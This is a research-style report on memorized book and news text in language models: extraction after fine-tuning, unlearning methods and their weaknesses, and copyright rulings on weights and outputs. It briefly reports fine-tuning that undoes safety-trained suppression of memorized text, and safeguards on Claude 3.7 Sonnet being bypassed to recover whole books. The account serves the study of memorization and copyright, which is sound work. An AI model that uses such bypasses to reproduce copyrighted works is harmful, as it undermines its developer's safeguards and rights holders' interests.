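If coverage averages 48.5% and 5.6% of the covered words are in runs of 50 words or more, only about 2.7% of a typical book came out in such runs. For the same-author tests, the figure is about 0.6%. The share varied widely between books. GPT-4o reproduced 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in such runs, and 44% of both *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*, though this took many separate outputs.

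Cooper's objection that chance and the detailed summaries may have inflated the coverage figures is still reasonable. As a check, Liu and colleagues compared outputs written for one book with an unrelated book and found an average coverage of 11.1%. That is well below 48.5%, but higher than the ordinary GPT-4o scored on the right books. So some of the increase after fine-tuning probably comes from the models writing more like novelists and using more of the stock phrases that novels share. The check can't measure how much the summaries contributed, because each summary described a different book from the one used for comparison.

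The long matches are much harder to explain away. One output contained 467 consecutive words of *The Hunger Games*. Of GPT-4o's matches longer than 20 words, 40% came from a different part of the book than the one summarized, so the summary could not have supplied their wording. One passage of Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children* appeared in response to 23 different summaries.

The fine-tuning data could not have supplied the reproduced text either. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, led the model to reproduce about as much of Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale* as fine-tuning on Murakami did. Fine-tuning on machine-written stories raised coverage only slightly and produced almost no long runs. Liu and colleagues conclude that recall returns when the fine-tuning data overlaps with what the model saw in pretraining, as Woolf's novels almost certainly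 do. But the machine-written stories also differ from Woolf and Atwood in style, and the researchers made this comparison on only one book. Fine-tuning on new fiction by human novelists would help show whether overlap or style explains the difference.

Llama 3.1 405B provides the clearest evidence that training a model as an assistant can hide most of its memorized text without removing it, because Meta released both the base model and the assistant. The base model reached 92.0% coverage, with blocks of up to 2,680 words. The assistant's coverage of the tested books was between 10.5 and 24.5%, and fine-tuning it on Murakami raised this to between 49.7 and 80.3%. Coverage of two French novels also rose, although all the fine-tuning data was in English.

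ParaPO might be just as easy to undo, since it also leaves the text in the weights. An output filter is harder for a customer to get around, because it runs on the company's computers and keeps working after the customer fine-tunes the model. Google's filter blocked some of the fine-tuned Gemini's output for *Sapiens*, by Yuval Noah Harari, but the model still produced 445 consecutive words of the book.

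## Unlearning the wording and keeping the content

A model that still holds a book in its weights may quote it again after a customer fine-tunes the model. Unlearning is meant to remove the text from the weights. Researchers divide the training data into a forget set, which the model should lose, and a retain set, which contains everything else. They compare the unlearned model with a counterfactual model trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Retraining would be the surest way to unlearn, but repeating a full pretraining run for every deletion request costs far too much. Practical methods therefore adjust the finished model to approximate the retrained one.

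Most unlearning methods try to remove knowledge of a text along with its wording, and most tests give them higher scores for doing so. This makes sense for private or hazardous information, but it harms a model whose developer only wants to stop it from quoting a text. A model that has never seen a novel can't recite it, but it also can't say how the novel ends, which this developer still wants it to know.

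### Training in reverse

The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training. The software adjusts the weights to make the forget set less probable, which means minimizing:

Loss(θ) = average of log P(x; θ) over all passages x in the forget set

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Negative Preference Optimization* why training a model to make a passage less likely ruins the model. The loss is the logarithm of the passage's probability, which has no lower limit, so cutting the probability from 1% to 0.01% lowers the loss as much as cutting it from 100% to 1%. Training therefore keeps changing the weights just as strongly after the model has stopped reciting the passage. Because the same weights also produce ordinary English, the model soon writes gibberish.

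Negative preference optimization, or NPO, eases off once a passage has become unlikely:

Loss(θ) = (2/β) × average of log(1 + (P(x; θ) / P(x; θ₀))^β)

Here θ₀ are the weights before unlearning, and β is a constant, such as 0.1. Apart from a scaling factor, this is the ParaPO loss without the paraphrase, so the model learns what to avoid but not what to write instead. Each update equals a gradient-ascent update multiplied by a weight w:

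w = 2r^β / (1 + r^β), where r = P(x; θ) / P(x; θ₀)

At the start, r and w are both 1. If each token in a 200-token passage becomes about a fifth less likely, the whole passage becomes roughly 10²⁰ times less likely, w falls to about 0.02, and NPO almost stops updating the model on that passage. Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove that, for a simple statistical model, the distance the weights move from their starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO.

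In a test on a model that had learned facts about 200 invented authors, NPO combined with further training on the retain set produced fluent but false answers about the forgotten authors and correct answers to other questions. That is a good result if the goal is forgetting, but for a developer who wants to keep a book's content, a model that confidently invents the plot would be worse than one that recites a few lines.

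### "Who's Harry Potter"

The best-known early attempt was *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), by Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich. They fine-tuned an assistant version of Llama 2 7B to replace what it knew about the books with plausible generic text. The original model completed "Harry Potter's two best friends are" with Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger, while the unlearned model completed it with a talking cat and a dragon. When a prompt described Ron and Hermione going somewhere, the unlearned model wrote that they went to the park to play basketball.

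Later tests found that the unlearned model still knew a good deal about Harry Potter. In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024), it did about as well as the original model on trivia about the series. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) describes getting facts about the characters by asking in Russian. A specially constructed prompt also made the model reproduce a well-known line of Dumbledore's word for word. The line appears on many websites, so reproducing it is weak evidence that the model retained the books' text.

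### Separate scores for wording and knowledge

MUSE scores wording and knowledge separately, so it can show whether a method removes one and spares the other. In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) started with a 7-billion-parameter model that had not seen the Harry Potter books. They fine-tuned one copy on the books and a fan website, and a second copy, which serves as the retrained model, on the website alone. They then applied eight unlearning methods to the first copy.

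The table gives the main results on a scale from 0 to 100. Its last row comes from *SAUL* (2026), which reports a newer method on the same test.

| Model | Wording of the books | Knowledge of the books | Knowledge of the fan website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| Retrained without the books | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NPO | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NPO with training on the retain set | 0 | 0 | 22.8 |
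| Who's Harry Potter | 18.0 | 55.7 | 63.6 |
| SAUL | 0 | 0.8 | 48.3 |

The retrained model can answer some questions about the books from what it read on the fan website, so a score of zero is not a success even by the usual standard. Gradient ascent and plain NPO left the model unable to answer anything. SAUL harms other knowledge much less, but it is also designed to remove what the books say.

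The Who's Harry Potter row is close to what a developer who wants to keep the content would hope for. The score for wording fell almost to the retrained model's level, while the model kept 94% of its score for knowledge of the books. The version of the method that Lee, Huang and colleagues tested differs from the fine-tuned model that Eldan and Russinovich released. It trains a second, "reinforced" model further on the books and combines the two models' predictions as they write:

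P(token) = P(token, original) − α × [P(token, reinforced) − P(token, original)]

If α is 1 and a word has a probability of 60% in the original model and 90% in the reinforced model, the result is 30%. The method therefore lowers the probability of words that extra training on the books makes more likely. It barely changes the probability of words that both models predict with near certainty.

The result did not hold for news. On a set of BBC articles, the same method lowered the score for knowledge of the articles from 63.9 to 21.2, below the retrained model's 33.1. NPO with training on the retain set, which had wiped out all knowledge of the Harry Potter books, did much better on the news articles. It lowered the score for wording from 58.4 to 1.2 and the score for knowledge only from 63.9 to 54.6, although the model also lost about a quarter of its score on other articles. A model can evidently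 lose a text's wording and still know its content, but the results on one dataset did not show which method would achieve this on the other. The models had also learned these texts through recent fine-tuning, and text from pretraining may behave differently.

*Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) also found that NPO removes wording more readily than content. Exact copies of the test stories disappeared, but measures of style and content did not return to baseline. The paper suggests that NPO may have changed how the model tells the stories instead of removing them.

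When Lee, Huang and colleagues enlarged the forget set of news articles from 0.8 to 3.3 million tokens, the models lost more of their other knowledge. The models also deteriorated with each successive deletion request. Newer methods have reduced the harm from a single request. *GROM* (2026) edits the weights without repeated rounds of training and reports a retained-knowledge score of up to 65.6 on MUSE, the highest of the methods compared. But like SAUL, it is meant to remove knowledge of the forgotten text.

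### Obliviate: changing selected tokens

Russinovich later worked on the narrower problem. Russinovich and Salem (2025), in *Obliviate*, want a model to go on answering questions about Harry Potter while losing the ability to quote the books. They adapt the goldfish loss to models that have already memorized a text:

1. Go through the passage and mark one token after every five as a target. Skip special tokens and any token to which the model gives a probability of 100%, since it has no sensible alternative to offer.
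2. At each target, take the model's ten most likely tokens, remove the target and scale up the rest so that they sum to one.
3. Train the model to match these new probabilities at the targets and its own original probabilities everywhere else.
4. Stop when the targets' probabilities fall below a chosen threshold.

The full loss is a weighted sum of the two aims:

Loss = λ₁ × (distance from the new probabilities at the targets) + λ₂ × (distance from the original probabilities elsewhere)

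Step 2 is the same calculation as banning the copyright tag, but the training builds the result into the weights, so someone who downloads the model can't switch it off. The second term matters just as much, because the model's general abilities dropped sharply when Russinovich and Salem left it out. Ordinary training on the remaining tokens would not have worked either, because it could have strengthened the model's memory of them.

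To test the method, the researchers fine-tuned four models of 6 to 8 billion parameters on ten synthetic articles of about 380 words each until the models could recite them. They then prompted each model from several points in the text and recorded the longest verbatim match. It fell from over 360 words before treatment to four or five afterwards. Results were similar for excerpts from ten well-known books that the models had seen in pretraining.

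These figures don't rule out near-verbatim copying. If a model recited a whole article and changed only the targeted tokens, the longest unbroken match would be about five words, and restoring the original would take roughly 80 changes. Russinovich and Salem report matches of four or five words and just over 60 changes. (They call the first measure the longest common subsequence, which normally allows gaps, but unrelated texts of this length would share far more than five scattered words, so the figure probably refers to unbroken matches.) When they targeted only about 2% of tokens, the longest match was 68 tokens, which recitation between the targets might also produce. But they show one output that moves on to entirely different content, and matching word pairs became much rarer, so at least some outputs did depart from the text. Rouge-L scores would show how many.

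The models lost little general ability. Most scores on four standard tests moved by less than a point, although Qwen 2.5 7B lost about two points on Winogrande, a test of common sense. None of these tests covers the treated texts. Russinovich and Salem wanted the models to keep the content of those texts but never tested them on it, so their main claim remains unverified.

### Removing weights that most text does not use

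Other methods look for the parts of a model that recitation depends on. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) does this without a list of texts to remove. Curvature here means how sharply the loss rises when the weights shift in a particular direction.

The loss on a memorized passage is very sensitive to changes in the weights along a few directions. Those directions differ from passage to passage, so the curvature of the loss along each one is low when averaged over a large body of text. Directions used for grammar or common reasoning matter for almost every passage, so their average curvature stays high. Weights with low average curvature are therefore good candidates for where wording is stored.

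The researchers ran about 20 million tokens through the model and used the results to split each layer's weight matrix W into simple components:

W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢ vⱼᵀ

The vectors vⱼ describe patterns in the layer's input, and the vectors uᵢ describe patterns in the loss gradients at its output. Cᵢⱼ is how much of the combination of uᵢ and vⱼ the weights contain. The product of the two patterns' strengths estimates the component's curvature. In three layers of OLMo 2 7B, the researchers kept the components with the highest curvature, up to 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero.

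They compared the edit with Balanced Subnet, which uses known memorized passages to learn which weights to switch off. Neither method had used the passages in this table.

| Model | Web passages recited exactly | Historical quotations recited exactly | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Balanced Subnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |

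The curvature edit worked better than Balanced Subnet on historical quotations, which were quite different from the passages Balanced Subnet had learned from. Near-verbatim copies, with at least three-quarters of the text correct, were also uncommon after the edit, at 8.8% for web passages and 23.8% for quotations. But the edit did considerable general damage. The edited model lost most of its advantage in predicting text over the smaller, unedited 1-billion-parameter model in the same family, which had a perplexity of 23.2. Many users would also count the loss of historical quotations as damage.

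### Editing single neurons

Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, make much smaller changes. Each neuron in the layers they edit adds a fixed list of numbers, its output vector, to the model's internal state, scaled by how active the neuron is. One neuron can contribute to many unrelated predictions, so switching it off would disrupt all of them. The researchers instead alter the vector so that it gives less support to one token in the memorized passage. They choose the change Δv that minimizes:

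‖W Δv − δe‖²

W converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, e selects the token to suppress, and δ is the desired change in its score. The smaller the result, the less the edit disturbs other tokens. The software searches for the position in the passage where an edit should give the most suppression for its size, makes that edit, and searches again.

The team used 634 passages that OLMo 7B could continue almost exactly for 20 tokens. They counted a passage as recoverable if any of 21 outputs, generated with several decoding methods, came close to the original. With at most five vector updates per passage, 24.5% remained recoverable. REVS, the most similar earlier method, left 32.0% recoverable and needed an average of 376 updates. Testing only the model's most likely output would have made REVS look slightly better, with 12.6% recoverable against 14.5%.

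Allowing 20 updates cut the recoverable share to 2.1% but spoiled 53% of correct predictions of the same tokens in other texts, compared with 19% for five updates and 4% for REVS. The method also lost its advantage on three other models, where REVS left fewer passages recoverable.

The damage adds up when a developer edits many passages in one model. After 50 passages with five updates each, perplexity on other text had risen by 1.3 from a baseline of 16.6. After 100 passages, it had risen by an average of 52.9, with a range of 1.5 to 108 depending on the order of the edits. A novel the length of the first Harry Potter book contains about 5,000 stretches of 20 tokens, so this method might work for a few notorious passages but could not remove a whole memorized book.

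### Removing attention heads

Attention heads are the parts of a model that use earlier tokens to predict the next one. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, removed heads that seemed unnecessary for ordinary prediction. They gave every head an on-off switch and trained the switches to turn off as many heads as possible without raising the loss on Wikipedia text.

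In GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019, this removed 729 of 1,200 attention heads. The model then recited 473 of the 5,540 sequences it had previously recited after a 32-token prompt, a drop of 91.5%. In Pythia 6.9B, removing 374 of 1,024 heads reduced the number of recited sequences from 20,000 to 3,500. Perplexity on Wikipedia text improved slightly in both models, from 10.1 to 9.2 in GPT-2 XL and from 6.9 to 6.7 in Pythia. Removing the same number of GPT-2 XL heads at random also stopped recitation, but raised perplexity to 147.

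The improvement is less impressive because the researchers had chosen the heads to suit that kind of text. They didn't test whether the models could still answer questions, and they checked only the most likely output. GPT-2 became less certain mainly on text it had memorized, which helps explain why recitation stopped. On that text, the gap between the scores of its two most likely tokens halved, from 7.7 to 3.9, while on other text it fell only from 2.0 to 1.8. When the researchers chose heads with a different benchmark, they removed a partly different set and recitation still fell sharply, so the memorized wording is probably spread over many heads.

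### Whether wording and facts are stored separately

The curvature experiment gives the most direct evidence on whether a developer can remove wording from the weights without removing facts. Merullo and colleagues tested the edited 7-billion-parameter model on several kinds of task.

| Task | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
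| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

Most facts survived an edit that removed nearly all verbatim recall, so factual and verbatim recall cannot rely on exactly the same weights. But they must share some, because the model lost facts far more readily than it lost reasoning. Arithmetic suffered even more than factual recall, although it seems to have little to do with quotation. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model set out every step exactly as the original had, but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

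Common facts survive the edit much better than rare ones. The edit barely affected questions about a country's largest city, but accuracy on questions about who runs a company fell by 78%. This is a problem if the model is meant to know a particular book, because few of a novel's facts, apart from the names of famous characters, appear often elsewhere in the training data.

*Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan) offers an explanation for the overlap. The researchers trained small models on 100 children's stories repeated 128 times. In a second experiment, they attached a string of random tokens to each repeated story. They then tried to find and switch off the neurons responsible for the memorized text. One technique removed the random strings very effectively with little harm to the model, but removed much less of the natural stories. A model can reuse what it has already learned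 about English when it memorizes ordinary sentences, but not when it memorizes random tokens. The researchers prove for a simplified network that training favours this reuse. If this holds for large models, the texts that developers most want to protect are also the hardest to remove after training.

### Setting neurons aside before training

Ghosal and colleagues conclude that a developer should prepare for removal while training the model. In their first attempt, repeated texts could change only certain neurons, and all other texts could change only the rest. It failed because the shared part of the model learned nothing from the repeated texts and came to depend on the neurons the researchers later removed.

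Memorization sinks avoid both problems. In the main experiment, all texts share 70% of the neurons in certain layers, and each text also activates its own selection from the reserved 30%. The selection depends on the text's identification number, so a repeated text always activates the same neurons. Other texts rarely activate that combination, so they do little to overwrite what it stores. A repeated text's wording can build up in its selected neurons, while patterns common to many texts keep strengthening the shared ones.

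After the earlier test on children's stories, the team trained models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on one and two billion tokens, mostly web text. Ordinary training made the repeated stories far more predictable than new ones. Deleting the reserved neurons closed at least half of that gap, and the models still predicted new stories about as well as ordinarily trained models did. They also did at least as well as models that had seen each story only once, so they kept some benefit from the repetition.

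This is an encouraging result for learning from a text without storing its wording, but half of the gap remained, and the researchers measured loss, not extraction. They also didn't ask questions about the stories, so it is unclear whether the details of each plot stayed in the shared neurons or disappeared with the other neurons. The developer must also recognize copies of the same text to give them the same number. The method still worked with errors in 10% of the numbers but worked much less well at 50%, so altered editions and short quotations would be a problem here too.

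### How removed text can return

Just starting the prompt at a different point can bring back wording that a model appears to have lost. Merullo and colleagues cite tests by Huang and colleagues in which, after gradient ascent, shifting the prompt's position raised the average exact match from 19 to 35 tokens. After the curvature edit, a similar shift raised it from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. A developer who tests only the prompts used during unlearning will therefore overestimate how well it worked.

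Further training is a greater threat. Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have removed memories completely, and they expect memorized text to resurface if someone fine-tunes the edited model. Unlearning may leave most of a passage's traces in place and disrupt only the last steps that turn them into output. Training on a few related examples could then be enough to repair those steps. Fine-tuning similarly led commercial models to reproduce long passages that safety training had suppressed. To distinguish recovery from new learning, a tester can give the same extra training to a model that never saw the text and compare how much of it each model recites.

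Quantization can also undo unlearning, without further training. Developers often quantize a model, storing its weights with fewer digits, to save memory. If unlearning moved a weight from 0.4312 to 0.4298, rounding to two digits turns both values into 0.43 and erases the change. Methods that make many tiny adjustments are more vulnerable to this than methods that set weights to zero.

The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists work by Fan and colleagues on unlearning that resists relearning. Methods that resist relearning may preserve less knowledge, though. In the Harry Potter comparison in *SAUL*, one such method kept 39.0 points of knowledge about the fan website, compared with SAUL's 48.3.

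Most of these methods also require the developer to know in advance which text to remove. NPO needs a forget set, Obliviate needs the passage, and output vector editing needs both the passage and a prompt that triggers it. A developer with a licensed archive has the articles, but would still have to find out which ones the model can recite and from which openings. Curvature editing and head removal don't need such a list to make their changes, although Merullo and colleagues used known memorized passages to choose which layers to edit. Because these two methods don't target listed passages, they act on everything the model has memorized, including quotations and rare facts that a developer may want to keep.

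## What copyright law asks of a model that has memorized a work

Whether the law requires a developer to remove a memorized book from a model's weights depends on what counts as a copy. Training a model on a book can produce three copies. The training copy is the file that the developer downloads, cleans and feeds to the model. If the model memorizes the book, its weights may hold another copy. The output copy appears when the model quotes the book to a user. Making any of these without permission infringes copyright unless an exception such as fair use applies, and a developer can be liable for one copy but not another.

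| Method | Training copy | Copy in the weights | Output copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the text out | Avoided | Avoided, except for stray quotations | Avoided, except for stray quotations |
| Deduplication, rewording | Still needed | Weaker | Rarer |
| Goldfish loss, differential privacy | Still needed | Weaker | Rarer |
| Banning a copyright tag | Still needed | Unchanged | Perhaps rarer, but untested |
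| Output filters, refusals, TokenSwap | Still needed | Unchanged | Rarer |
| Unlearning | Already made | Weaker | Rarer |

A developer can't train on a text without copying it first. Even training only on paraphrases requires giving the original to the program that writes them. But in the United States, judges who decide whether the training copy was lawful also consider what the finished product shows users, so a method that affects only the output can help defend the training.

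### Whether the weights contain a copy

*Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) reports that more than a hundred pending lawsuits accuse AI developers of infringing copyright. Until November 2025, courts and litigants paid little attention to model weights. Then courts in London and Munich reached opposite results a week apart.

In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters sued because ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine songs in response to simple requests. The Munich Regional Court inferred from the output that the model had memorized the lyrics, since they were too long and distinctive for the matches to be a coincidence. It held that the weights contained copies of the lyrics, reasoning that a copy still counts if people need a machine to perceive it, even when the words are stored as probabilities.

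OpenAI relied on an exception in EU law for text and data mining, which lets people copy works in order to analyse them automatically. The court accepted that this exception could cover assembling training data. It did not extend the exception to memorized lyrics, because keeping a whole work in the model goes beyond analysis and interferes with the author's ability to profit from the work. The court also held OpenAI responsible for the output, because the company chose the training data and users needed only simple prompts. OpenAI has appealed.

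*Getty Images v. Stability AI* concerned Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Getty, a photo agency, dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training had taken place in Britain. It argued instead that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The High Court judge, Joanna Smith, agreed that something intangible, such as a set of weights, could be an infringing copy, but only if it contained the work or had contained it at some point. She found that Stable Diffusion's weights did not store Getty's photographs.

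The rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. GEMA had shown that particular lyrics came out of the model. Getty argued only that making the weights had involved copying its pictures, not that the weights stored them. The English judge might have had a very different case to decide if Getty had presented an extraction test on individual photographs.

US courts have refused to treat a model as an adaptation of everything in its training data, but Lemley and Cooper report that the courts have not yet decided whether a model that has memorized a particular work contains a copy of it. The US Copyright Act defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, with or without a machine. In *The Files are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model that has memorized a work meets this definition. They reject a comparison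 between models and video recorders, because a recorder can copy any film but doesn't come with films inside. They also argue that users who try to extract text don't cause the memorization, because how much a model memorizes depends on the developer's choices in training.

Lemley and Cooper, one of whom also wrote the earlier article, predict that courts will not go that far. Copyright law has never had to decide whether information that might or might not produce a work is a copy of it, and they find little help in the statute or past cases. They expect judges to take a functional approach and find a copy only where the work is easy to extract. They consider this approach unsatisfying as policy and suggest changes to the law. Lemley formerly represented AI companies in several of these cases, as the article discloses.

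The two views lead to the same conclusion about a model like Llama 3.1 70B, which continued the first Harry Potter book from its opening words. They can lead to different conclusions about a commercial model that recites a book only after someone bypasses its safeguards. If memorization alone makes the copy, the safeguards are irrelevant. If the test is how easily the text can be extracted, the same weights might count as a copy when anyone can download them but not when users can reach them only through a filter. "Straightforward" also has no numerical threshold. A passage with a probability of 0.1% takes about a thousand attempts on average to extract, which is tedious by hand but trivial with a script.

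If a model's weights contain a copy of a work, publishing them distributes that copy, and US law allows courts to order the destruction of infringing copies. An output filter would be no defence to a claim based on the copy in the weights, so the developer would need a method that keeps the wording out of the weights, such as the goldfish loss, or one that reliably removes it.

### Fair use and the training copy

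US judges weigh four factors to decide whether copying was fair: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original. They are more sympathetic to a "transformative" use, which serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original.

Training usually involves copying whole works, which can weigh against fair use under the third factor. In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), however, the federal appeals court in New York gave more weight to how much text reached the public. Google had scanned millions of books in full and showed three-line snippets of them in search results. The court found this fair, although the plaintiffs had pieced together up to 16% of a book from snippets.

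Two California rulings from June 2025 applied similar reasoning to language models. In the first, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), the court held that training on books and scanning purchased copies were fair use, but building a permanent library from pirated books was not. Anthropic later settled with the authors for $1.5 billion.

In *Bartz*, Judge William Alsup assumed for the sake of argument that Anthropic's models had memorized the plaintiffs' books. This didn't change the result, because Anthropic had put filters between the models and their users, and the plaintiffs did not allege that any infringing copy had reached a user. Alsup added that infringing output would have made it a different case. Researchers later recovered whole books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet by bypassing its safeguards, which showed that the filters were imperfect but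 not that ordinary users were receiving books.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided two days after *Bartz*, Judge Vince Chhabria also called training highly transformative. The plaintiffs' expert could not get Meta's models to produce more than 50 words from any of their books. Chhabria ruled for Meta because he considered the evidence of market harm thin, but he suggested that authors might win by showing that machine-written books were flooding the market for their own.

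The choice of plaintiffs probably mattered. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized *Sandman Slim*, by the plaintiff Richard Kadrey, far less thoroughly than *1984*. An author whose book the model had memorized thoroughly could have given the court very different evidence, even though Meta had treated all the books alike.

### A loss for a product that quoted nothing

The first federal appeals court to rule on copying for AI training decided against the developer. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, had built a search engine for lawyers using headnotes from Westlaw, a competing service owned by Thomson Reuters. Headnotes are short summaries of the legal points in a court opinion. Ross's contractor used thousands of them to write questions for about 25,000 training memos, each pairing a question with passages from court opinions.

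In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026), Judge Montgomery-Reeves wrote for the Third Circuit that Westlaw's headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use of them was not fair use. Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose.

Ross's search engine returned only passages from court opinions, which are not copyrighted, so its users never saw a headnote. A developer could therefore stop its model from quoting a work and still be liable for copying the work in training. Rewording the headnotes as questions did not protect Ross either. The lower court compared 2,830 headnotes with the contractor's questions and found 2,243 of the questions so close to the headnotes, and so unlike the underlying opinions, that no reasonable jury could deny the copying. Ross did not dispute the copying on appeal.

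The ruling may not extend to general-purpose models. Montgomery-Reeves noted that Ross's system did not generate text, and a chatbot that answers questions on any subject resembles a newspaper less than Ross resembled Westlaw. Still, copyright lawyers expect litigants to test the reasoning in other AI cases almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

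### Copies in ChatGPT's conversation logs

The lawsuits against OpenAI in New York have produced the largest public counts of copying in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed in September, reports that the company's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for articles by the New York Times and other publishers and found 24 verbatim reproductions. In a parallel case brought by novelists and other authors, OpenAI (2026) reports a similar search for 212 books.

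| Who searched | Texts | Conversations | Copies found | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert | News articles | 20 million | 24 | 0.00012% |
| Publishers' experts | News articles | Various samples | – | 0.000002–0.00011% |
| OpenAI's expert | Books | 20 million | 14 | 0.00007% |
| Authors' side | Books | 108 million | 31 | 0.00003% |

The plaintiffs' own experts found rates at or below OpenAI's, so it is hard to dispute that this copying is rare. Even the highest figure is about one conversation in 830,000. The longest verbatim passages the brief reports from the news articles were 29 and 43 words long. Most of the book passages had 32 words or fewer, and the two longest had 67 and 122.

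(OpenAI adds that none of the 14 made up more than 0.017% of a book. That cannot be right for the 122-word passage unless the book has over 700,000 words, more than twice the length of *A Game of Thrones*.)

These counts cover only copies of the plaintiffs' works, not everything ChatGPT copies. They also include the effect of OpenAI's safeguards, so they are weak evidence of what the weights contain. At the rate OpenAI's expert found, a billion conversations would still include about 1,200 copies from these publishers' articles.

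Both sides also tried to make the models quote the articles. OpenAI's expert tried more than 9,400 adversarial prompts on 19 articles and recovered an average of 2.3% of their content. Experts for three of the publisher groups used over 250 million prompts, along with models and settings unavailable in ChatGPT. By OpenAI's account, they recovered parts of fewer than 2.6% of the articles, and on average less than 4.4% of each of those articles.

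OpenAI compares this 4.4% with the 16% in the Google case. The comparison favours OpenAI but is loose, because the average could be low even if a few articles came out nearly whole. The small percentages also apply to a very large collection. The Times alone is suing over about six million articles, and 2.6% of that is more than 150,000.

### The publishers' answer

The publishers' main answer is that OpenAI copied their articles in full and for their original purpose, delivering news to readers, as PayAuthors reports in *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). This argument does not depend on how often ChatGPT quotes them. They add that the defendants' own experts admit the models did not need news articles to generalize. If so, OpenAI would find it harder to justify the copying as necessary for a new purpose.

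The Times and the Daily News group's motion against OpenAI covers only training. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*, they are holding back their claims about OpenAI's output until the court resolves a request for sanctions. To show that OpenAI used a particular article, they require that 80% of its three-word sequences appear in OpenAI's copy and that the two texts share a run of 16 words. This test applies to the training copy, so its result would be the same even if the model passed every extraction test.

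Potential damages explain the emphasis on training. US law allows $750 to $150,000 for each infringed work if the owner registered it in time. At the maximum, 24 works copied in conversations would cost OpenAI $3.6 million. The publishers' experts say that OpenAI trained on 6.3 million of their articles, which at the minimum comes to about $4.7 billion. OpenAI disputes the registration of millions of these articles and whether each counts as a separate work, but the training claim would still be far larger even if most of them were excluded.

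OpenAI replied that pretraining was transformative and that its case differs from Ross's, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). The US Department of Justice has filed a statement supporting OpenAI's fair use defence. Judge Sidney Stein had not ruled when the two sides exchanged these briefs in late October 2026. A win for OpenAI would not settle every question about output, since the company accepts that a claim about a particular response would need its own analysis.

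### Copying without quoting

A model can infringe copyright without repeating a sentence. In the authors' case, Judge Stein held that a reasonable jury could find ChatGPT's responses about George R. R. Martin's novels substantially similar to the originals because they used Martin's setting, plot and characters. IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs* (2025) quotes Stein contrasting these responses with the news summaries in an earlier ruling, which had repeated facts in a different style and structure. Stein did not decide whether the responses about Martin's books were fair use.

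News is much safer than fiction for a developer who wants a model to know texts without reciting them. Unlike the facts in a newspaper, a novel's events are invented, and a detailed enough retelling can take protected expression even if every word is new. The usual extraction measures would not detect such a retelling. CopyBench's check for borrowed events and characters comes closest.

OpenAI argues that ChatGPT's summaries resemble those on Wikipedia and that nobody would read one in place of a 576-page novel. That seems right for a short plot summary but less convincing for an outline of a sequel that reuses an author's characters, which the authors also complain about. Still, the law does not protect every fact about a fictional world, and answering who a character married is very different from retelling the book scene by scene.

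### Song lyrics and the role of the user

Lyrics are hard for a developer to protect because they are short, appear on many websites, and are often exactly what a user wants. In March 2026, Concord, Universal and ABKCO asked a California court to rule that Anthropic had infringed copyright in the lyrics of 499 songs, both in training Claude and in Claude's output (PayAuthors, *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics*, 2026). Anthropic answered that training was fair use and that users, not the company, cause any output of lyrics (PayAuthors, *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers*, 2026).

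The Munich court rejected a similar argument about users. In California, Judge Eumi Lee seemed open to Anthropic's fair use defence at a hearing on October 21 and suggested that "mash-up" lyrics written by AI might be fair use, as Law360 reported in *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. But nine days later, Lee called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained of getting no clear answers about the categories of output at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

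Those categories also matter for measuring copying. Claude might write out a whole song on request, slip a famous line into a wedding speech, or mix phrases from several songs. An exact-match test would catch the whole song, probably miss the single line, and be of little use for judging the mixture. A single overall copying rate would hide differences that could decide a copyright case.

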